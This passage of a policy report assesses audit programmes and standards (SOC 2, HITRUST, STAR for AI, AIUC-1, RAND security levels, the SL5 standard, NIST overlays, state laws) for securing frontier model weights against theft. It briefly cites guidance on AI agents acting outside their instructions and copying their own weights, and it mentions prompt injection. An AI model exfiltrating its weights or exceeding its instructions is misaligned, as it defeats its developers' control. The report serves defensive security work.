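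CSA issued version 1.1 within a year of version 1.0 and about three months after the guidelines for CPAs. Because versions can change this quickly, the registry entry and the auditor's opinion should both state the version, or a reader could look up the wrong controls.

### AIUC-1 and the AICPA's partnership

AIUC-1 is a set of requirements for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

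An accredited audit firm collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. AIUC retests certified agents every quarter between annual audits.

The certificates cover particular products. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it had obtained one for aIQ Capture, an AI platform it developed. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for false answers, unsafe content and prompt injection. The announcement identifies the product and the types of test, which is more than many companies publish about their SOC 2 reports. But these tests examine how an agent behaves in use, so an agent could pass all of them while an intruder copied the underlying model's weights from another company's servers.

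This emphasis is reasonable for AIUC's customers, since many companies that sell agents rent the underlying model and have no weights to protect. Zeltser quotes two risks from the framework, "prompt injection" and "unauthorized AI agent actions". Either could cause an agent to leak secrets, but neither describes the theft of a model's files. AIUC-1 is therefore a weaker source of criteria for weight security than HITRUST's AI requirements or CSA's matrix.

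*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on October 19, 2026 that the AICPA had partnered with AIUC. The two organizations describe their offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, the offering is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

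The descriptions of the offering don't make clear whether customers will receive a single SOC 2+ opinion or a SOC 2 report sold together with an AIUC certificate. The Journal of Accountancy and Bramwell both call it an "assurance certification", which suggests a certificate. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) calls it a "combined" assurance, which could mean either. The Professions Cloud is also an independent guide to AI tools, so its wording is weak evidence of what an auditor will sign. The partnership is therefore not yet a precedent for a SOC 2+ opinion on AI criteria.

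If a CPA firm signs one opinion on both the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 criteria, it takes responsibility for the conclusions on AIUC-1 and has to decide how far it can rely on AIUC's technical tests. If customers instead receive a SOC 2 opinion and a separate AIUC-1 certificate, they have to compare the scopes themselves. For example, the SOC 2 report might cover the company's whole cloud service, while the certificate covers one agent that runs on it.

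Zeltser raises objections that a joint offering would have to address. AIUC does not define "AI agent", so a vendor has considerable freedom to choose what the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms that compete for repeat business have a reason to be lenient. CPA firms face the same pressure in SOC 2 examinations, so the AICPA's involvement would not remove it.

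Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which companies paid to rate their debt and which gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their company has a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if agents it had certified caused insured losses. This is a fair answer for the insurance part of the business.

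It would be less convincing for model weights, because an insurer would pay only for losses its policy covered. If the policy covered the developer's lost revenue but not the victims of a later cyberattack, the insurer's incentive to be strict would be too weak. HITRUST expects insurance to cover the risk that remains after a company applies its controls. This works reasonably well for a company's own costs after a breach, but a payment to the developer does not retrieve the weights or protect anyone else from their misuse.

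AIUC-1's quarterly tests are more promising to borrow. A developer's access lists can change in a day, but a reader of an annual report may not learn of a problem for many months. Every quarter, an auditor could count the people with access to the weights, and the developer could send the count to eligible readers. Zeltser notes that an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. A weight-security programme could require the developer to provide them.

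### What a developer could take from these programmes

The table compares the arrangements as of early December 2026. HITRUST appears twice because its certificate and the SOC 2+ report have different rules.

| Programme | Owner of the added criteria | Who may assess | What the company receives | What the public can see | Relevance to weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 + HITRUST | HITRUST | A CPA firm with permission to use the framework | The CPA firm's opinion on both sets of criteria | Only what the company announces | Depends on whether the company adds the AI requirements |
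| HITRUST AI security certificate | HITRUST | An assessor HITRUST has accredited | A certificate from HITRUST | Mainly what the company announces | Covers access and encryption, but only for deployed systems |
| SOC 2 + NIST SP 800-53 | NIST | Any competent CPA firm | The CPA firm's opinion on both sets of criteria | Only what the company announces | Has strong optional controls, which the baselines omit |
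| STAR Attestation, including STAR for AI | CSA | A CPA firm that follows CSA's guidelines | The CPA firm's opinion on both sets of criteria | An entry in CSA's registry | The AI matrix links controls to model theft |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | An auditor AIUC has accredited, with tests by AIUC | A certificate from AIUC | Mainly what the company announces | Little, because it concerns how agents behave |
| AICPA and AIUC offering (pilot) | AICPA and AIUC | Not settled publicly | A certification, possibly with a combined opinion | Not settled publicly | Probably little if it relies on AIUC-1 |

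A developer that wanted to add model-weight security criteria today would do best to start from STAR for AI. CSA has written AI requirements, CPA firms can attest to them, and the public can see in the registry that an examination took place. The developer could keep this structure but replace the broad matrix with a shorter, stricter set of criteria. It could also reuse the wording of the two NIST enhancements on exfiltration and dual approval.

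All of these programmes give the company much freedom over scope. This is tolerable when a customer is buying a particular product, since the customer can check whether the report covers it. People at risk from stolen weights need the examination to cover every copy, including copies of models the developer has not released or announced. The criteria could require the developer to identify all its copies and include each location in the examination. A developer that left out its research cluster would then fail that criterion, and the auditor could no longer give a clean opinion on the full set of criteria.

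Demand is a harder problem. Zeltser considers requests from buyers the clearest reason for a company to obtain AIUC-1, and much the same is true of HITRUST and STAR. A developer's business customers have less reason to pay for evidence about its weights. Someone else, such as a government that buys AI services or the developer's insurer, would probably have to ask for the examination.

The new programmes also have no scale for how difficult a developer's models are to steal. An auditor could conclude that a developer restricts access to its models whether the developer is prepared for a careless employee or for a foreign intelligence service. Writing a useful limit on access or a realistic exfiltration test requires first deciding which attacker the developer should be able to stop. RAND's security levels are based on the attacker each level should stop.

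## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard as a source of criteria

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. It also lists measures for each level. An auditor could test some of them fairly easily, such as a limit of 20 people who can copy the weights, but RAND did not write the lists for auditors. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, has since published the first version of a standard for SL5. Its format is closer to a set of audit criteria than RAND's lists are, but it is far from complete.

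### How RAND built the levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies. With their help, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Some are common, such as exploiting software that the developer has not updated or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others are rarer, such as picking up the signals that electronic equipment gives off, or an armed break-in. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to attacks of that kind that were not publicly known.

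RAND then sorted attackers by their skills and resources into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade has all the abilities of the grades below it. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each grade, assuming the target was an ordinary technology company with basic security. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Those eight matter mainly to developers that worry about foreign intelligence services and not just criminals.

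RAND used these ratings to help decide which level each defence belonged in. A defence generally appears at the lowest level where the attackers could realistically carry out the attack it counters. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly to make sure that no single failure would expose the weights. RAND calls each level's list a benchmark, and the benchmarks are cumulative, so a developer meeting the SL3 benchmark must also implement everything in SL1 and SL2.

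| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random (OC1) | Encrypt the weights; log who opens them; install software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; require hardware security keys; have outsiders test the defences |
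| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders (OC3) | Allow access only through interfaces that make copying difficult; let no more than 20 people copy the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups (OC4) | Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave; have staff try to smuggle the weights out |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Keep weights on an isolated network or in specialized tamper-proof hardware; let nobody work on the system alone |

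SL3 is the first level whose benchmark is designed to address insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a developer at SL2. SL3 also introduces independent layers of security, each of which should protect the weights even if all the others fail. The benchmarks require two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

### Why meeting a benchmark does not prove a level

An auditor can check whether a developer meets the SL3 benchmark, which is a set of security measures, by counting the people with access, reading approvals and visiting data centres. Checking whether the developer is at SL3 is much harder, because that is a prediction that cybercrime groups and insiders would probably fail to steal its weights. The developer can hire a skilled team to attack it, as the benchmark requires, but if that team fails in a month, a criminal group might still succeed in a year.

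RAND warns against treating the benchmarks as proof that a developer has reached a security level. It describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform a security team's decisions. The measures in them are RAND's estimate of the minimum needed for each level. A developer could implement all of them and still lose its weights to an attack that none of the experts knew about, and RAND assumes such attacks exist. RAND also accepts that a developer could reach a level with somewhat different measures. An auditor could therefore reasonably conclude that a developer met criteria based on the SL3 benchmark, but not that the developer was at SL3.

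Even a developer that actually meets a given level could lose its weights. RAND defines SL4 as security that can "likely" stop most standard operations by OC4 attackers. If a developer's defences have a 95% chance of stopping each such operation, and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten operations succeeds.

The experts also disagreed about the measures, mostly at the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed in the details on SL3, where some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed much more on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

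Two of the measures that are easiest for auditors to test were among the most controversial. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the developer reduced the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights, which some thought very useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. An auditor can measure compliance with either limit precisely, but this doesn't show whether the limit is set at the right level.

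The benchmarks also become outdated. RAND published them in 2024 and expected them to need corrections, with especially rapid changes to the measures specific to AI, such as detecting malicious prompts. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. If criminals gain abilities that only states had in 2024, a developer could keep every measure in the SL3 benchmark and no longer be at SL3. Anyone adapting the benchmarks for an audit would have to review them regularly.

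### What developers claim

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies for handling dangerous capabilities in their models. Some of these companies use RAND's levels to describe how well a model's weights should be protected.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about how it uses RAND's security levels. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could substantially help people cause severe harm with biological or similar weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams that improve AI, at a comparable cost.

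In a footnote, Google DeepMind explains that its levels follow RAND's goals and principles, not its benchmarks. This is consistent with RAND's advice and lets the company adopt better measures as they appear. But it also means that readers cannot assume Google DeepMind has implemented RAND's SL3 list, or plans to. The framework describes its own level 3 in one sentence, which mentions preventing any one person from gaining access alone, strengthening infrastructure and preventing data theft.

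"Security Level 2+", which isn't one of RAND's levels, takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the attackers RAND assigned to SL3. The additions may include background checks, teams that look for insider risks and more realistic attack tests. These are sensible, but none limits how many people can copy the weights.

Google DeepMind can also accept a level lower than the recommended one if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the higher bar for misuse but criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgement. An outside examination could help address that reliance, but the company would first have to turn its levels into specific measures.

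Anthropic also separates what it recommends from what it promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one section of recommendations for the whole industry and another for the company's own safety roadmap, both in the version that took effect on February 24 and in the one that took effect on July 8. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry recommendations include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

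According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about its level 4. The argument has some merit, since a thief who can't steal one company's model might steal a similar one from a competitor. But an auditor can't test a recommendation to the industry, because it doesn't describe Anthropic's own controls.

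It isn't clear that every developer meets even the SL2 benchmark, which requires weights to stay on servers. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, the lead author of the SL5 Task Force's standard said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. However, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the levels to research secrets, suggests that most frontier developers might already follow practices close to those it lists for the lower levels. Neither source is strong evidence about any particular company, so an examination of even the modest SL2 measures would give readers information they cannot currently get.

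### The SL5 Task Force's standard

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the group, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at frontier AI organizations fall short of that level. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is meant to defend against attackers comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

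The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's text, then fill in some of its blanks and add guidance for SL5. For example, NIST's control SC-29 requires an organization to use diverse technologies for components it chooses. The overlay applies this to the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities. Each connection must have at least two in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data. An auditor could check this by inspecting the devices and the purchase records.

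Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay because high-security organizations already use and trust the NIST catalogue and could easily adopt the additions. For an examination, this format has an advantage over RAND's benchmarks because it gives the auditor numbered requirements with established wording and shows exactly what the Task Force added to NIST's requirements for SL5.

Version 0.1 has 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families, such as access control and personnel security. It covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, including special buildings, secure chips and staff vetting. Ten of the controls add little beyond a reference to another NIST publication, which covers risks from suppliers.

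### Three of its controls

The control most specific to weights is SC-7(10), on exfiltration. The standard places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated parts of the developer's network with no outside connection. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. The text of a model's answers is small enough to get through, but copying the weights through the same connection would take too long to be useful. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft or the thief has a valid password.

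This defence depends on the limit being low enough, and the standard doesn't set one. Thiergart and colleagues list the threshold as an open question because it depends on the size of the model and the attacker. For SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving in a year should not exceed, say, 5% of the size of the weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes, the limit would be 100 gigabytes a year, so copying all the weights would take 20 years.

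A thief may not need the full file. RAND notes that models still perform well when each weight takes up only four bits, which would shrink this model to 500 gigabytes and cut the time needed to steal it to five years. It adds that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. That would be 125 gigabytes, which would take 15 months to steal. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. A criterion written only as "5% of the weights" would leave the developer to choose which size to use.

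Like NIST, the standard also lets the developer choose how often to run exfiltration tests, so two developers could meet SC-7(10) with very different limits and test schedules.

Under AC-3(2), the control on dual approval, the developer chooses which actions need two people, but the overlay directs it to focus on those that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. At least one of the two approvers for any operation on the weights must belong to the small group with the highest clearance. The system must enforce dual approval technically, for example by giving each person only part of a key. Neither person can then act alone, which makes this much stronger than a written policy that managers should consult a colleague.

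PS-3 requires the developer to screen people before giving them access. The overlay has five clearance levels for staff. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and with references. The developer must repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest.

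The 13-month interval is longer than the one in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which requires extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights. Because RAND's levels are cumulative, a developer that screened people every 13 months would meet this SL5 control but miss a measure that RAND requires from SL3 up. The overlay may compensate with intensive monitoring between screenings, and its checks may be more thorough. Anyone combining the two documents into one set of criteria would still have to choose an interval.

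### Gaps in the standard and the need for government help

Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 requires many controls that version 0.1 lacks, including most in existing high-security baselines. They plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the US Department of Defense's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information, and to map SL5 to it in later versions. An online *SL5 Control Catalog* also starts from Impact Level 6, changes the selection of controls and offers optional additions. An engagement letter that said only "SL5" would leave unclear which of these texts the auditor should use.

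Some important requirements aren't in the 43 controls. The rules for buildings have no direct NIST equivalent, so they are in a separate part of the standard that draws on US intelligence agencies' specifications for secure rooms. The staff clearance levels are defined in another document. An auditor who looked only at the numbered controls would miss the building rules and much of the detail about staff clearance.

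The developer also decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection. An auditor could confirm that every model on the developer's list had the right controls even if the developer had left a more dangerous model off it. The criteria would need a rule for choosing the models, such as a capability test with a fixed threshold.

Parts of the standard depend on things a developer cannot simply buy. The chips that run the model must keep the weights hidden even from the host computer, and chipmakers have to build in this protection years before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips still have gaps. They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data, or secure long-distance links between sites against attack by a state. If the links can't be secured, developers may have to carry large files between sites on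 encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

Developers may need government help, above all to vet staff. A private company can check public records and interview references, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with foreign agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information or new legal powers. Governments could also give developers access to stronger encryption devices and to a programme of trusted chip suppliers. RAND also expects that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5, which it considered impossible to reach in 2024.

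The standard lets a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its secure buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An independent auditor could make the certification somewhat more credible by checking the officer's or manager's work, with a specialist's help on questions such as whether a wall blocks radio signals.

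### Which levels a developer could use now

SL3 is the best source of criteria for an examination today. It is the lowest level that addresses insiders, the experts' disagreements about it were mostly over details, and many of its measures concern the weights directly. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy. An auditor could check these requirements against access lists and approval records.

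RAND's SL3 text still needs editing before it can serve as audit criteria. RAND suggests limiting the total data that leaves through one type of interface to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It also gives an example quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month, with at most 50 accounts. If everyone used the full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, which is 60% of a 1-terabyte model. An auditor could not apply both limits, though they are only examples in a report that was never meant as a standard. Other measures, such as the requirement for an "extremely capable" outside team, are too vague to test as written.

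SL1 and SL2 are easier to use but add less, because much of their content, such as staff training and two-factor login, overlaps with controls auditors already see in SOC 2 examinations. A few SL2 measures would be worth adding, particularly the rules that weights stay on servers and that the developer either prevents unauthorized copies or regularly searches for them. RAND also sets deadlines that the trust services criteria lack. At SL2, a developer has 21 days to install security updates on the systems that run its service, and at SL3 it has seven days for critical ones.

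A developer could borrow individual measures from SL4 without claiming the level. It could wait at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious change. It could also run software inside the protected system that keeps trying to send data out. The full benchmark is much harder to adapt. It requires, for example, a review of the source code in all hardware, and RAND singled out network cards and the chips that run AI models as particularly large gaps.

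The SL5 standard is more useful for its format than for the security level it covers. Following that format, a developer could take NIST's wording for AC-3(2) and fill in the blank with "making a full copy of the weights", an action for which RAND already requires several approvals at SL3. The Task Force has no comparable overlay for SL2 to SL4, so someone would have to write one from RAND's text. They might also need RAND's permission, which is required for commercial reuse of its publications, and a CPA firm that printed RAND's measures in paid reports probably would.

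RAND includes several government standards by reference, so even a complete rewrite of its own measures would not cover the whole benchmark. SL3 requires the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which US contractors use to protect sensitive government information. SL4 adds controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for most federal cloud services, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence.

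## Government guidance and rules as a source of criteria

Besides the general security standards that RAND cites, government agencies and legislatures have written texts that deal with model weights directly. Drawing criteria from an official text would make it harder for critics to accuse a developer of writing its own. But most of the texts that describe specific measures are voluntary, and binding rules mostly let developers decide the level of protection.

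### Advice, publication duties and set values

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, states that organizations "should consider the following best practices". An auditor could confirm from meeting minutes that a developer had considered these practices, even if the developer decided to adopt none of them.

A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they approach a list of topics, including how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". An auditor could check that a developer had published a description and, if the description was specific enough, that the developer followed it. However, the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer with lax security may satisfy the publication requirement by describing that security honestly.

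An auditor can check a control more specifically when its values are set. In a draft overlay, NIST (2026) would have organizations scan for vulnerabilities "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes" and at further intervals they choose. The auditor can list the year's deployments and check for a scan at each one. The organization still decides which changes are significant and how long the intervals are.

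### The NSA and CISA guidance

NSA published its guidance in April 2024 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In a short section on weights, NSA recommends that organizations harden the interfaces that give access to the weights, protect the storage hardware "as feasible", and isolate the storage, for example in a separate and highly restricted part of the network. Elsewhere, NSA recommends two-person control over access to the weights. It also recommends encrypting the stored files and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use keys without releasing them.

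Much of the government guidance overlaps with RAND's lists but lacks their numbers. NSA advises limiting access to "a set of privileged users", which could mean ten people or a thousand. "Aggressively isolate weight storage" is a reasonable instruction to an engineer, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a network meets it. Two-person control is easier to test, because an auditor could ask one administrator to try opening a weight file alone and see whether the system blocks the attempt.

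The guidance also has the wrong audience for this purpose. NSA wrote it for organizations that run AI systems someone else developed, and NSA's press release (2024) mentions owners of national security systems and defence contractors. The guidance would suit a contractor that runs a licensed model on its own servers. A frontier developer also runs models, but its most valuable weights may be on a training cluster. For development, NSA refers readers to an earlier set of guidelines, and both documents are voluntary.

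NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. It mentions weights only briefly, but recommends that developers pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy them. This matters for drafting criteria because a criterion that considered only theft by humans would miss copying by an agent.

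### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST's planned AI overlays for SP 800-53 are more promising because they build on numbered controls. NIST started the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on October 20, 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), an executive order of September 29 tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project still covers ordinary AI systems, including the predictive models that companies use for routine decisions.

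NIST proposes overlays for five uses of AI, including one on security controls for developers. The January 2026 outline assigns that overlay to NISTIR 8605C. NIST planned to release drafts of the introductory volume and the overlay on predictive AI by the end of June 2026, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, as updated in October, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. A developer therefore has no official overlay to give its auditor, and may not have a final one for some time.

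The developer overlay could also turn out less specific than an auditor would like. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to two other NIST documents, one on secure development practices for generative AI and a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. Like other mappings, it may not specify how strictly a developer must apply the controls.

The January outline gives some idea of what to expect. In it, NIST tailors eleven sample controls for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. For ten of them, it adds only discussion, which in SP 800-53 explains a control without adding requirements. NIST fills in values only for the scanning control. For SC-7(10), the enhancement on exfiltration, NIST suggests that how often to test may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is, but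 it leaves the choice to the organization.

NIST applies SC-7(10) to the deployment and maintenance of a model but not to its training, reasoning that ordinary IT methods may prevent theft during training. This would be a serious gap for a frontier developer, whose newest weights sit on the training cluster for months before release, though it may be reasonable for a company with a résumé-screening model. The outline also assumes that an organization has implemented the moderate-impact baseline, which is lower than the FedRAMP High controls that RAND requires at SL4. NIST intends to revisit that assumption, and the developer volume may well differ on both points.

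NIST's outline would improve on RAND's text by extending least privilege, the principle that everyone should have only the access they need, to software, including AI agents and training pipelines. A developer could meet RAND's SL3 limit on how many people can copy the weights and still let several automated accounts copy them, so a criterion should count both people and automated accounts.

The overlays would also come with ready-made tests. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) acknowledged that AI security guidelines are often too general and that organizations need ones that can be assessed consistently. They noted that assessors can apply SP 800-53A, NIST's existing procedures for assessing the controls, to the overlays. A CPA firm could adapt these procedures instead of writing its own. It would still need to list every control it tested,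 because the overlays are voluntary and NIST invites organizations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also preparing a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that any organization can aim for, and a profile ranks those outcomes for a particular setting. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025), gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for securing AI systems, for using AI in cyber defence, and for resisting attacks that use AI.

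The draft profile adds little on the theft of weights. Protecting stored data gets priority 1 for securing AI systems, but the advice is that "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." Megas and colleagues explain that the remedies, such as encryption and backups, are the same as for other software. Data in transit and physical access get priority 3, with the same advice. A developer worried about spies would probably rank physical access much higher, but the profile is for every organization that uses AI, most of which have no weights that a foreign government would break in to steal.

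An auditor would gain little by adding these outcomes to a SOC 2 examination. "The confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected" is about as general as the trust services criteria, and a developer could meet it with the controls it already shows its auditor. The draft does list related SP 800-53 controls for each outcome, which could help someone choose more specific criteria. The draft's comment period closed in January 2026 and NIST held working sessions in April and May, but the project page, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

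### The AI diffusion rule and the White House framework

For a few months in 2025, a US rule attached security conditions to model weights. That January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most capable closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could send such weights to many destinations without a licence, but only if the facilities that stored them met listed security requirements. The rule's requirements for data centres seeking a standing authorization to receive chips drew on FedRAMP High.

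An auditor could have tested much of this, since FedRAMP High consists of numbered controls with many of their parameters already set. But on May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Even if enforced, the conditions would have applied only to weights that left the country, so a developer that kept every copy in the United States would not have had to meet them.

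The Trump administration then chose a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it sets no security requirements for developers' weights. It directs agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on that access, and it rules out using the section on the framework to create a mandatory licence.

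The administration finalized the framework in August, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it did not release the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or who has access to the document. Even if the framework contains good requirements for weights, a CPA firm could use them only in a report restricted to people with access to the framework.

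### The EU's Code of Practice

Unlike the American guidance, the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine providers that fail to meet it. "Adequate" is too vague for an auditor to measure against, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

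Signatories first set a security goal, which names the attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This resembles RAND's method, and the minimum roughly matches the attackers RAND assigns to SL3. Signatories must then implement measures that meet the goal, and an appendix lists many of them.

For unreleased models, the appendix includes a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, alerts for any copying to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and limits on physical access. An auditor could test all four measures. The register is particularly useful because it could serve as the list of copies that a developer adds to a SOC 2 examination as additional subject matter.

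Other parts of the Code would need more work. It does not cap the number of people with access or the amount of data that can leave. Signatories can replace listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives, so an auditor would have to judge whether a replacement was equally good, which is harder than checking a key length. Signatories can also introduce measures in stages as their models become more capable. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing such a model, but few accountants could judge which of two models is more capable.

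### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and how it takes account of national and international standards. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

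Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) mentions another frontier safety bill that passed in Illinois.

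These laws could still help an auditor, because developers have to follow what they publish. If a developer's framework stated that no more than 20 people can copy its weights, the state could penalize the developer for giving 30 people that ability, and a CPA firm could use the same limit as a criterion. A developer could also make a fuller, voluntary set of weight-security criteria binding on itself by naming it in its framework. But the laws give developers little reason to be so precise. A vague description is harder to violate, and SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. Google DeepMind, for example, describes its own level 3 in a single sentence, which would give an auditor hardly anything to test.

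California's incident-reporting rules also cover weight theft narrowly. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a foreign government had copied its newest model could therefore have no duty under that definition to report it to the state.

### Federal proposals for outside audits

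Several federal proposals would go further and require outside checks. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to cover the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights in their frameworks. They would also each have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed through NIST's AI center, to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

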